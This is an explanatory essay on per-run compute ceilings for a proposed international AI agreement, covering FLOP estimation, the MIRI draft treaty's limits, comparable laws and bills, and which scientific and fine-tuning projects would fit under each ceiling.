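# Setting compute ceilings that admit fine-tuning and science but not frontier training

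## What is a per-run compute ceiling, and why would a shared facility use one?

A per-run compute ceiling is a limit on how much arithmetic one AI training job may use. Whoever controls the computers estimates the size of a proposed job and refuses it if the estimate is above the limit. The idea is part of plans for an international agreement that would stop the training of more powerful AI models while leaving people free to use, study and adapt existing ones.

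Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one such plan as a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans until someone can do it safely. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) One incentive for states to join would be access to AI infrastructure for permitted work.

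Under those provisions, a university group that wants 64 chips for a month, or a ministry that wants an existing model to handle its national language better, would have to bring its job to a monitored facility, quite possibly one that serves many countries. The operator would have to approve or reject each job before it starts. It couldn't rely on the limits of the hardware to rule out frontier training, because a site with enough chips for dozens of countries' science may well have enough for a frontier training run too.

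*The Closing Window* (2026), which studies a regime based on the MIRI draft, leaves running finished models unrestricted on the grounds that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. Training, however, needs an admission rule. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which include an authority's approval before training begins.

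An operator refuses any run above a ceiling, whereas a run above a threshold stays lawful but triggers a duty, such as reporting it or letting inspectors watch. For example, a company that passes the threshold in the EU's AI Act must notify the European Commission and assess its model's risks, and may then carry on. Much of the literature uses "threshold" for both. The "Strict Threshold" in the MIRI draft is a ceiling, while its lower "Monitored Threshold", where approval and monitoring begin, is a threshold in the sense used here.

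### Pretraining, adaptation and distillation

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. Pretraining is the first, general stage of training. It often uses trillions of tokens and accounts for most of the arithmetic in most models. The ceiling should keep out frontier pretraining, which is pretraining at or near the largest scale anyone is using at the time.

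Adaptation is any further training of an existing model, called the base model. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as ten thousand answered questions about crop disease. In continued pretraining, they apply the pretraining method to a large body of new text or code, for example to add a language. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well.

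Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It can happen at any stage of training because it is defined by where the training data comes from. A job that looks like ordinary fine-tuning may be distillation from a frontier model, and a facility could not tell the difference by counting the student's training operations.

### Estimating a job before it starts

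The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures the amount of computation, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s (operations per second) measures speed.

For a language model the amount follows from two planning figures. As Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain in a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, passing one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much. That makes six:

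FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule is approximate but fairly accurate. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Some jobs need an adjustment. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. When fine-tuning leaves some parameters frozen, each frozen parameter requires about four operations per token instead of six. Training on very long texts takes more compute than the rule predicts.

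Computing centres don't grant time in FLOP, however. They grant GPU-hours, one AI chip in use for one hour, and the conversion is:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The H100's peak is about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. Utilisation, the share of that peak a job achieves, is the least certain term in the formula. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language-model training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and fine-tuning on a related chip. They assume only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating attempts.

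Fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens is a small job. It takes 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP (6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^9). At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so the job needs about 34 H100-hours, or about four hours on a machine with eight H100s. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume, it costs about $50 to $100.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, listed xAI's Grok 4 model in mid-2026 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate rests on vague public statements from xAI and could be far off. At the same 40% utilisation, the run would take about 350 million H100-hours and cost roughly $500 million to $1 billion.

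| Run | FLOP | H100-hours at 40% utilisation | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: 8 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10^19 | 34 | 2 minutes |
| Pretraining a small model: 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 | 53,000 | 2 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 27 million | 3 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 350 million | 40 years |

A thousand chips would make frontier pretraining hopelessly slow. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes about five months.

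An operator is better placed to check a run's compute than a regulator who reads a company's declaration. The operator can make one estimate from the parameters and tokens the applicant states and another from the chips and hours used, and the two should roughly agree. Erben and colleagues found that they differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, across 23 models with enough published detail to calculate both. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, accepts an error of 30% either way. Errors of that size hardly matter when the largest run in the table uses ten million times as much compute as the smallest, but they would matter to a project just under the ceiling.

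The operator can also cap a job's compute without relying on the applicant's claims. Even at full utilisation, an H100 cannot exceed about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour in 16-bit arithmetic, or about twice that in an 8-bit format. A job with a budget of 1,000 H100-hours therefore stays below about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 16-bit, and the operator can cut it off when the hours run out. But this bound overstates the compute used by inefficient jobs, by a factor of ten for a reinforcement learning project that runs at 10% utilisation. An operator who relied on the bound alone would therefore turn away work that the ceiling permits.

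### Why count operations at all?

A compute ceiling limits training compute as a proxy for limiting what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for this proxy. An operator can calculate the compute before training starts from the planned model size and amount of data. An outsider can check it without seeing the model's design or training text, which matters when states that distrust one another share a facility. Compute is also harder to game than a test score. A developer might hold down a model's score on a particular test without making the model much weaker, but with a given method, less compute generally means a weaker model.

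Compute is linked to capability by scaling laws, which are regularities measured across many training runs. As compute grows, together with parameters and data, a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose early versions scored near zero on arithmetic problems before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute's link to risk is even less direct, because risk also depends on who uses the model and on how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of compute as a proxy, still call it "a very crude proxy for risk".

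Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, considers compute thresholds too crude for the way governments use them. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that predictions of which abilities appear at which scale have a poor track record. Part of the evidence is that small models now beat large ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years.

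These comparisons are weaker than they look because they rank models by parameters, and training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. One model in the Commission's guidelines has 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, on 36 trillion tokens. That is nearly twice the compute used to train the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the table. So a small model may beat a large one partly because it was trained on more tokens.

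Hooker's wider point still holds, since better data and better methods do get more out of each operation. Some gains add little or no training compute, such as those from letting a model reason at length before it answers or giving it search and other tools. Heim and Koessler accept estimates that enhancements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

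Compute is least informative about fine-tuning jobs, which is awkward for a facility that admits them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) restates Hooker's objection and adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining. A fine-tuned model inherits abilities from its base model, and the new job's FLOP count doesn't measure them. Two fine-tuning jobs of the same size could start from a weak model and a very strong one.

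A single ceiling also restricts some fields more than others. Hooker points out that multilingual models need extra compute for each language they cover, while biological models tend to need less than language models. A facility shared by many states would have plenty of applicants building multilingual models, and they would reach the ceiling sooner.

A per-run figure also leaves out the work that leads up to the run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models account for much of the rest. A good deal of that work could be run as separate jobs, each small enough to stay under a ceiling.

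MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes most of this. Ideally, it argues, the limit would apply to capability itself, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and a dangerous one may be impossible to contain once it does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests cannot cover every risk a model might pose, even after training. An operator who must decide before a run starts therefore has to rely on something known by then, and compute is the best candidate anyone has proposed.

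That argument seems right, but it shows only that a facility needs some advance measure. It doesn't make compute a more precise one. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model would take and that its own figure is a gamble. To improve the odds, the draft treaty would restrict research into better algorithms, which would slow one of the changes that make compute a worse guide each year.

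Most people who defend compute as a measure defend it for thresholds, not ceilings. Heim and Koessler want it used as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination but does not by itself settle what happens to them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that compute should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead, which is how a ceiling uses it. The reasoning is that a crude measure should have minor and reversible consequences. A badly placed threshold leads to an unnecessary report, while a badly placed ceiling leads the facility to refuse a useful project or approve a dangerous one.

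The two camps also disagree about how high the threshold should be. Heim and Koessler suggest that, other things equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. MIRI wants the threshold well below today's frontier models because nobody knows where the danger begins. I suspect they disagree less about how good a proxy compute is than about how bad the worst outcome could be.

Refusing many harmless projects is tolerable if the worst outcome a ceiling might prevent is permanent loss of control over AI, but absurd if that outcome is only a somewhat better chatbot.

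Under the MIRI draft, the operator would look at how a job trains its model, as well as how large the job is, when the job falls between the Monitored Threshold and the Strict Threshold. Inspectors would probably work from a list of algorithms that existed before the agreement and flag any run that used a newer one.

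## What limits have been proposed or enacted, and what was each one for?

The MIRI draft explains its numbers in more detail than any other proposal for a global limit. Scher and colleagues set a Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and a Strict Post-training Threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The post-training limit applies to adapting existing models, so a shared facility would probably reach it more often than the ban at 10^24.

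### The MIRI draft

Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the authority that runs the agreement. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the government responsible must report the run before it begins and supply the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing. During training, the authority may ask for copies of the unfinished model and may order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. Runs above 10^24 are illegal unless the authority has granted an exception for a field such as medical technology.

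The limit of 10^23 FLOP replaces the limit of 10^24 when a job starts from an existing model. Scher and colleagues define post-training as any training that follows a model's pretraining, plus any training of a model that existed before the agreement. Continued pretraining of an older model therefore falls under the lower limit. If a ministry wanted to spend 3 × 10^23 FLOP teaching an existing open model the country's national language, the operator would have to refuse. The ministry could still apply to train a new model from scratch with three times as much compute, although the result would very likely be worse.

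In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, and at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the limits work out as follows:

| Limit | H100-hours | Cost | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22: approval and monitoring begin | 7,000 | $11,000 to $21,000 | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10^23: ban on larger adaptations | 70,000 | $110,000 to $210,000 | 6 months | 3 days |
| 10^24: ban on larger training runs | 700,000 | $1.1 to $2.1 million | 5 years | 1 month |

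MIRI set its lowest limit high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. They assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which makes their times shorter than those in the table. Models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. By monitoring runs just above the limit, the authority could also see how far algorithms had improved despite the research ban.

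On the same assumptions, 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24, and MIRI thinks a run that long might be detected. The chip limit fits the 10^23 limit less well, because 16 chips would reach 10^23 in 73 days. A group with about $500,000 of lawfully unmonitored hardware could therefore carry out the largest permitted adaptation, and then exceed it, without an inspector on site. The group would be breaking the rules from 10^22 onwards, but the authority would need a way to find out other than inspection.

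MIRI begins its argument for 10^24 by acknowledging that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. Scaling laws don't answer this, because someone would still have to work out which real-world abilities come with a given prediction error, and because the laws assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares setting the limit to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

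MIRI also thought that the best models of 2025 might already be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would substantially help novices with biological and chemical weapons, and there were anecdotes about AI speeding up AI research. There is now stronger evidence of that speedup. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. MIRI singles out the ability to do AI research because a ban on that research would be harder to verify if many people had models that could do it.

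The limit also contains a margin for algorithmic progress. MIRI imagined that an agreement would take one to two years to come into force, and used an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. On those figures, a 10^24 FLOP run on the agreement's first day would be equivalent to a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at 2025 efficiency. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. The limit would therefore have let new models reach roughly the level of good open models from 2025. MIRI suspects that progress is faster than threefold a year, which would make the new models better still.

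One practical argument for a higher limit was that a 10^26 run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a 10^24 run on 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight.

The adaptation limit is instead meant to deal with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of these models, so no authority could stop people from using them. But inspectors could prevent large modifications, because those need a lot of chips. An adaptation at the 10^23 limit would add 2.5% to the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. MIRI's essay on the numbers doesn't base the limit on any measurement of what an extra 2.5% of compute can do.

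### Is 10^24 too low?

The obvious criticism of the 10^24 ceiling is that many widely used models were trained with more compute than that. The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 500 times the ceiling. A laboratory could lawfully download and use a model but be forbidden to train a weaker one.

MIRI knowingly set its ceiling below today's frontier models, even though it says they aren't yet dangerous in the sense it cares about. It argues that the unacceptable level of capability is probably somewhere above the current frontier, but nobody can say how far above, and a limit that turned out to be too high could not be undone. MIRI's only aim is to prevent superintelligence, and it recommends staying below the frontier as a precaution, whereas someone who wanted to protect jobs might want to hold AI at its present level for its own sake.

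Scher and colleagues add that states have accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. These precedents show that such limits are possible, but they are an imperfect match for the MIRI draft, which leaves every existing model in service, whereas the naval powers got rid of the ships that exceeded the limit.

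This makes the 10^24 figure less decisive. If people may keep models trained with 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and adapt them with another 10^23, the most capable systems under the agreement will almost certainly be adapted old models. Their abilities would depend on the adaptation limit, which MIRI justifies least.

### Other proposals for a global cap

The figure of 10^24 is older than the MIRI draft. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban above that level, which the treaty calls the Moratorium Threshold, and regulation above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21. Between the two, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. A run of 10^21 FLOP takes about 700 H100-hours, or four days on a machine with eight chips, so these duties would reach well into ordinary university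 research. (The treaty counts 32-bit operations, while most large training runs use shorter number formats, so its figures don't translate exactly.)

Miotti's ban goes further than MIRI's. It covers possessing and using a system above the limit as well as developing one, and it applies to armed forces as well as civilians. By mid-2025, such a rule would have required states to withdraw the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues counted, including many that anyone could already download. Miotti expected both limits to fall over time because better algorithms would let developers build dangerous systems with less compute.

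Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023. Several would reserve the largest runs for one international institution. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and would prohibit anyone from developing models above 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti and Akash Wasil, in a separate paper, proposed a multinational consortium for models above 10^24. Everyone outside the institution would therefore face a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP under Bilge's plan and 10^24 under Miotti and Wasil's.

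Other proposals use compute only to decide which models need oversight. Robert Trager and others suggest 10^24 for a scheme in which an international body would certify each country's regulation. The campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25, alongside the number of parameters and whether a model is likely to surpass GPT-4. Whether development could continue would then depend on tests for dangerous abilities. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others would draw the lines at "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk, and give no compute figure. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a compute threshold for rigorous oversight, with a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause a project.

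The figures range from Miotti's 10^21 to Bilge's 2.5 × 10^25, a factor of 25,000. Most of that spread comes from comparing bans with much milder rules. The figures for an outright ban on new training differ by only a factor of 25, with Miotti and MIRI at 10^24 and Bilge at 2.5 × 10^25.

### The laws

Under the European Commission's guidelines for the EU's AI Act, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission chose that figure because it is roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy, though the duties are lighter for many open models.

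Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market or society. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It can also argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk despite its size. (A separate rule, based on one third of the original model's compute, governs companies that modify someone else's model.)

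California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The codified text, available from Counsel Stack, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

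The figure of 10^26 came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report training runs above that size to the federal government, and it set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's earlier SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have used a threshold of 10^26.

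All of these figures are thresholds: none of the laws forbids a training run because of its size.

### Bills in the US Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill now before Congress, would come closer to a ceiling. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. Its permanent ban on superintelligence applies based on capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

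The bill's second measure, a pause on advanced AI development, does set a compute threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. Work on such systems would stop at once until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department. The threshold would therefore start as a ceiling and later become a licensing threshold. A training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, about 4 × 10^25 operations, would exceed the ceiling during the pause.

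Reason criticises the bill for outlawing AI that is already in use. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors' own press release said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. The objection applies only to the list of traits, not to the compute figure, but it shows why an operator would find a number easier to apply. Nobody can tell before a run whether the finished model would "greatly" accelerate research.

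Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, points out that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar also wants a narrower bill in the next Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. When asked how that ban would work, Casar referred back to the broader bill.

Another pending bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, follows the older pattern. It would set up a federal testing programme for advanced systems. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill defines these as systems trained with more than 10^26 operations.

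### Why the treaties' numbers are lower

The table sorts the figures by size. Both of the MIRI draft's bans, at 10^23 and 10^24, are far below the 10^26 threshold for California's reporting requirement.

| FLOP | Proposal or law | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti | Developers must show safeguards |
| 10^22 | MIRI draft | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft, for adaptation | Ban |
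| 10^23 | Bilge | Only a joint laboratory may develop models |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | Documentation |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft; Miotti | Ban |
| 10^24 | Trager and others | International regulation |
| 10^25 | PauseAI | Tests decide whether development continues |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notification, testing and risk reduction |
| 10^25 | Sanders–Casar bill (pending) | Temporary pause, then a federal charter |
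| 2.5 × 10^25 | Bilge | Ban |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Safety reports |
| 10^26 | US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Reports to the government |
| 10^26 | AI Risk Evaluation Act (pending) | Federal testing |

Scholefield and colleagues noticed that proposals for international agreements generally use lower figures than laws do. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24, for example, is a hundredth of California's threshold of 10^26. Much of the gap comes from the difference between a ceiling and a threshold, but it is surprising that the ceiling is the lower of the two. One would expect a government to require reports at much less compute than it bans, and Heim and Koessler recommend that order.

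The order is reversed because a reporting threshold is the first step in a longer process, while a ceiling has no later step to rely on. After a model crosses a reporting threshold, regulators see the report, the developer tests the finished model, and somebody can still act on the results. Lawmakers can therefore set the threshold near the frontier, where it covers the few models they most want to know about and exempts everyone else from reporting. With a ceiling, if dangerous models turn out to need less compute than it allows, the operator will already have approved one. The people who set the ceiling therefore want a wide margin below the point where they think danger might begin.

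Whether a limit is a ceiling or a threshold doesn't fully explain how high it is set. Miotti's 10^21 is a threshold for safeguards, and it is 100,000 times lower than California's. Trager's 10^24 is also a threshold. The Sanders–Casar pause would be a real ceiling, yet it is ten times higher than MIRI's. The remaining differences mostly reflect disagreement about how bad the worst outcome could be. Lawmakers will also accept a low number when the duties attached to it are light, as the EU did with 10^23.

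An operator therefore can't just copy a threshold from existing law. A facility that used California's 10^26 operations as its ceiling would admit runs with 25 times the compute of DeepSeek-R1 and refuse only the largest known runs.

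## Which scientific and adaptation projects would fit under these limits?

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would admit nearly all fine-tuning and most scientific models, but exclude at least three large biology models and some of the language models that governments now fund. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would admit the biology models, but also DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. No single ceiling separates scientific models from near-frontier models well, because Evo 2, a DNA model, took about two thirds as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.

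### Real projects, from smallest to largest

Most of the figures below for finished models come from a comparison in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues). These estimates leave out the extra computation that long inputs require, so Evo 2's true figure is somewhat higher.

Compute figures are scarcer for adaptations, because developers who disclose anything tend to disclose a cost instead. *AI's Never Just One Thing*, by Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing open models, gathers several of these costs. The table converts them to FLOP by assuming $2 per H100-hour, as Hugging Face does, and 40% utilisation. The results can easily be off by a factor of two. For Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the conversion gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas a calculation from its 32 billion parameters and 36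 trillion training tokens gives 6.9 × 10^24.

| Job | FLOP | H100-hours at 40% utilisation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10^19 | 34 | Calculated |
| Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B on 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1,700 | Calculated |
| VibeThinker, a small model fine-tuned for coding | 5.6 × 10^21 | 3,900 | Cost |
| *Limit at 10^22* | | *7,000* | |
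| Evo 1, a DNA model | 1.3 × 10^22 | 8,800 | Published estimate |
| Qwen2.5-Math, continued pretraining on mathematics | 1.8 × 10^22 | 12,500 | Cost |
| Pythia 12B, a language model for research | 2.2 × 10^22 | 15,000 | Published estimate |
| Continued pretraining of a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of a new language | 4.2 × 10^22 | 29,000 | Calculated |
| *Limit at 10^23* | | *70,000* | |
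| Evo 2 7B, the smaller version of Evo 2 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 71,000 | Calculated |
| OLMo 2 13B, a fully open language model | 4.4 × 10^23 | 310,000 | Published estimate |
| xTrimo, a protein model | 6.0 × 10^23 | 420,000 | Published estimate |
| *Limit at 10^24* | | *700,000* | |
| ESM3, a protein model | 1.07 × 10^24 | 750,000 | Published estimate |
| EDEN, a DNA model | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 million | Calculated |
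| Evo 2 40B | 2.25 × 10^24 | 1.6 million | Published estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | Published estimate |
| Falcon 180B, a language model from a government institute in Abu Dhabi | 3.8 × 10^24 | 2.7 million | Published estimate |
| *Limit at 10^25* | | *7 million* | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 27 million | Published estimate |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 350 million | Published estimate |

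Even a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP leaves room for ordinary fine-tuning. Hugging Face users have published nearly 1,000 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B, and each would have had to train on about 200 billion tokens to reach that limit. But the ceiling would exclude Pythia, which researchers built to study how language models learn, and Evo 1.

A ceiling of 10^23 would allow every adaptation in the table but exclude most of the larger models that scientists and non-profit groups have trained from scratch. A ceiling of 10^24 would allow those too, except the largest biology models. A ceiling of 10^25 would exclude only general-purpose models at or near the frontier, and would allow DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

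VibeThinker shows how much a small training job can achieve when it starts from a good base model. Weibo, a Chinese social media company, spent $7,800 adapting it from Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had made with about $25,000 of further training on a general model that cost about $410,000. Together, the two adaptations cost 8% as much as the general model. According to Hugging Face, VibeThinker does as well on coding tasks as the previous generation of large commercial models. All three steps would be lawful under the MIRI draft.

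### How much text an adaptation limit allows

Whether an adaptation fits under the limit depends as much on the size of the base model as on the amount of new data, because the same amount of compute can train a large model on far less text than a small one.

| Base model | Parameters used per token | Tokens at 10^22 | Tokens at 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion | 210 billion | 2.1 trillion |
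| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 45 billion | 450 billion |
| Evo 2 40B | 40 billion | 41 billion | 410 billion |
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 70 billion | 24 billion | 240 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4.1 billion | 41 billion |

A ministry that wanted to add its national language to Llama 3.1 405B would reach the MIRI draft's adaptation limit after training on 41 billion tokens, or very roughly 300,000 books. That is plenty for a specialist vocabulary but quite possibly too little for a language the model barely knows. DeepSeek-V3 is larger, with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them on each token, so the ministry could train it on 11 times as much text. A limit in FLOP would therefore push applicants towards base models that use only a small share of their parameters on each token.

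### Weather, materials and images

A weather or materials group can use GPU-hours to find its project in the table. Training a model on 64 H100s for a month takes about 46,000 GPU-hours, or 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, that project would need approval but would use less than a tenth of the permitted compute.

Much of the computing in these fields wouldn't count as training. Scher and colleagues define a training run as computation that optimises an AI model's parameters. A conventional simulation of the atmosphere or of a crystal doesn't do that, so no training limit would apply to it, however large it was. The same goes for running a finished forecasting model.

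Training compute for image models has also stayed low. Stable Diffusion 3 took less than 10^23 FLOP, according to its developer, and in mid-2025 Epoch AI found no image model above 10^25. Video models take more. Meta's Movie Gen used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 exceeded that level. Epoch AI also searched for audio, biology and game-playing models above 10^25 and found none.

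### What a ceiling of 10^24 would cost biology

The scientific models above 10^24 in the table are all biological. Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life, and can predict which mutations are likely to cause disease without being trained for that task. Brixi and colleagues also trained a version with 7 billion parameters, using less than a twentieth of the compute. The larger version was more sensitive to deletions in some kinds of RNA genes and better at predicting how fast messenger RNA decays, but the smaller one was still useful. On that evidence, a ceiling of 10^24 would have made the team's model somewhat less accurate but would not have ended the project.

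A larger increase in compute came with a larger improvement. Evo 2 took about 180 times as much as Evo 1. When the researchers had each model write a bacterial genome, nearly 70% of the genes in Evo 2's versions resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for Evo 1. Evo 2 also had much more varied data, so compute doesn't account for all of the improvement, but researchers who see gains this large with scale will want to keep scaling.

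EDEN is closer to medical use. In *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026) used it to design enzymes that insert long stretches of DNA at chosen places in the human genome, which could be useful for gene therapy. Half of the enzymes were active in human cells. They also used it to design a small set of antimicrobial peptides, 97% of which were active. Training the model's 28 billion parameters on 9.7 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developers would have had to cut training compute by almost 40% to fit under the ceiling.

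ESM3 would need a compute cut of only 7%, which its developers would hardly have noticed. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* gives the compute as over 10^24 FLOP, but the model's 98 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that Brixi and colleagues list for it imply only 4.5 × 10^23. The most likely explanation is that the model saw its data more than once. An operator would have to ask how many tokens a model will process, counting repeats, because an applicant who reported only the size of the dataset could get approval for a run more than twice the stated size.

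So a ceiling of 10^24 would do moderate damage to biology today and more to the next generation of models, which would probably start at Evo 2's scale and grow. A ceiling of 10^25 would allow those models about four times Evo 2's compute.

### What Europe's public facilities already grant

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers, already does much of what a shared facility would do. It grants time on its machines to researchers, public bodies and companies in many countries, and measures these grants in GPU-hours.

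Beginners can get small allocations quickly. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) offers access within two working days, first come, first served. *Get access to services and infrastructure of the AI Factory*, from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, lists up to 5,000 GPU-hours for entry-level access and 20,000 to 90,000 for research projects. More experienced companies can get up to 50,000 hours over three months under EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. Larger requests go through the Large Scale mode, which runs for up to a year.

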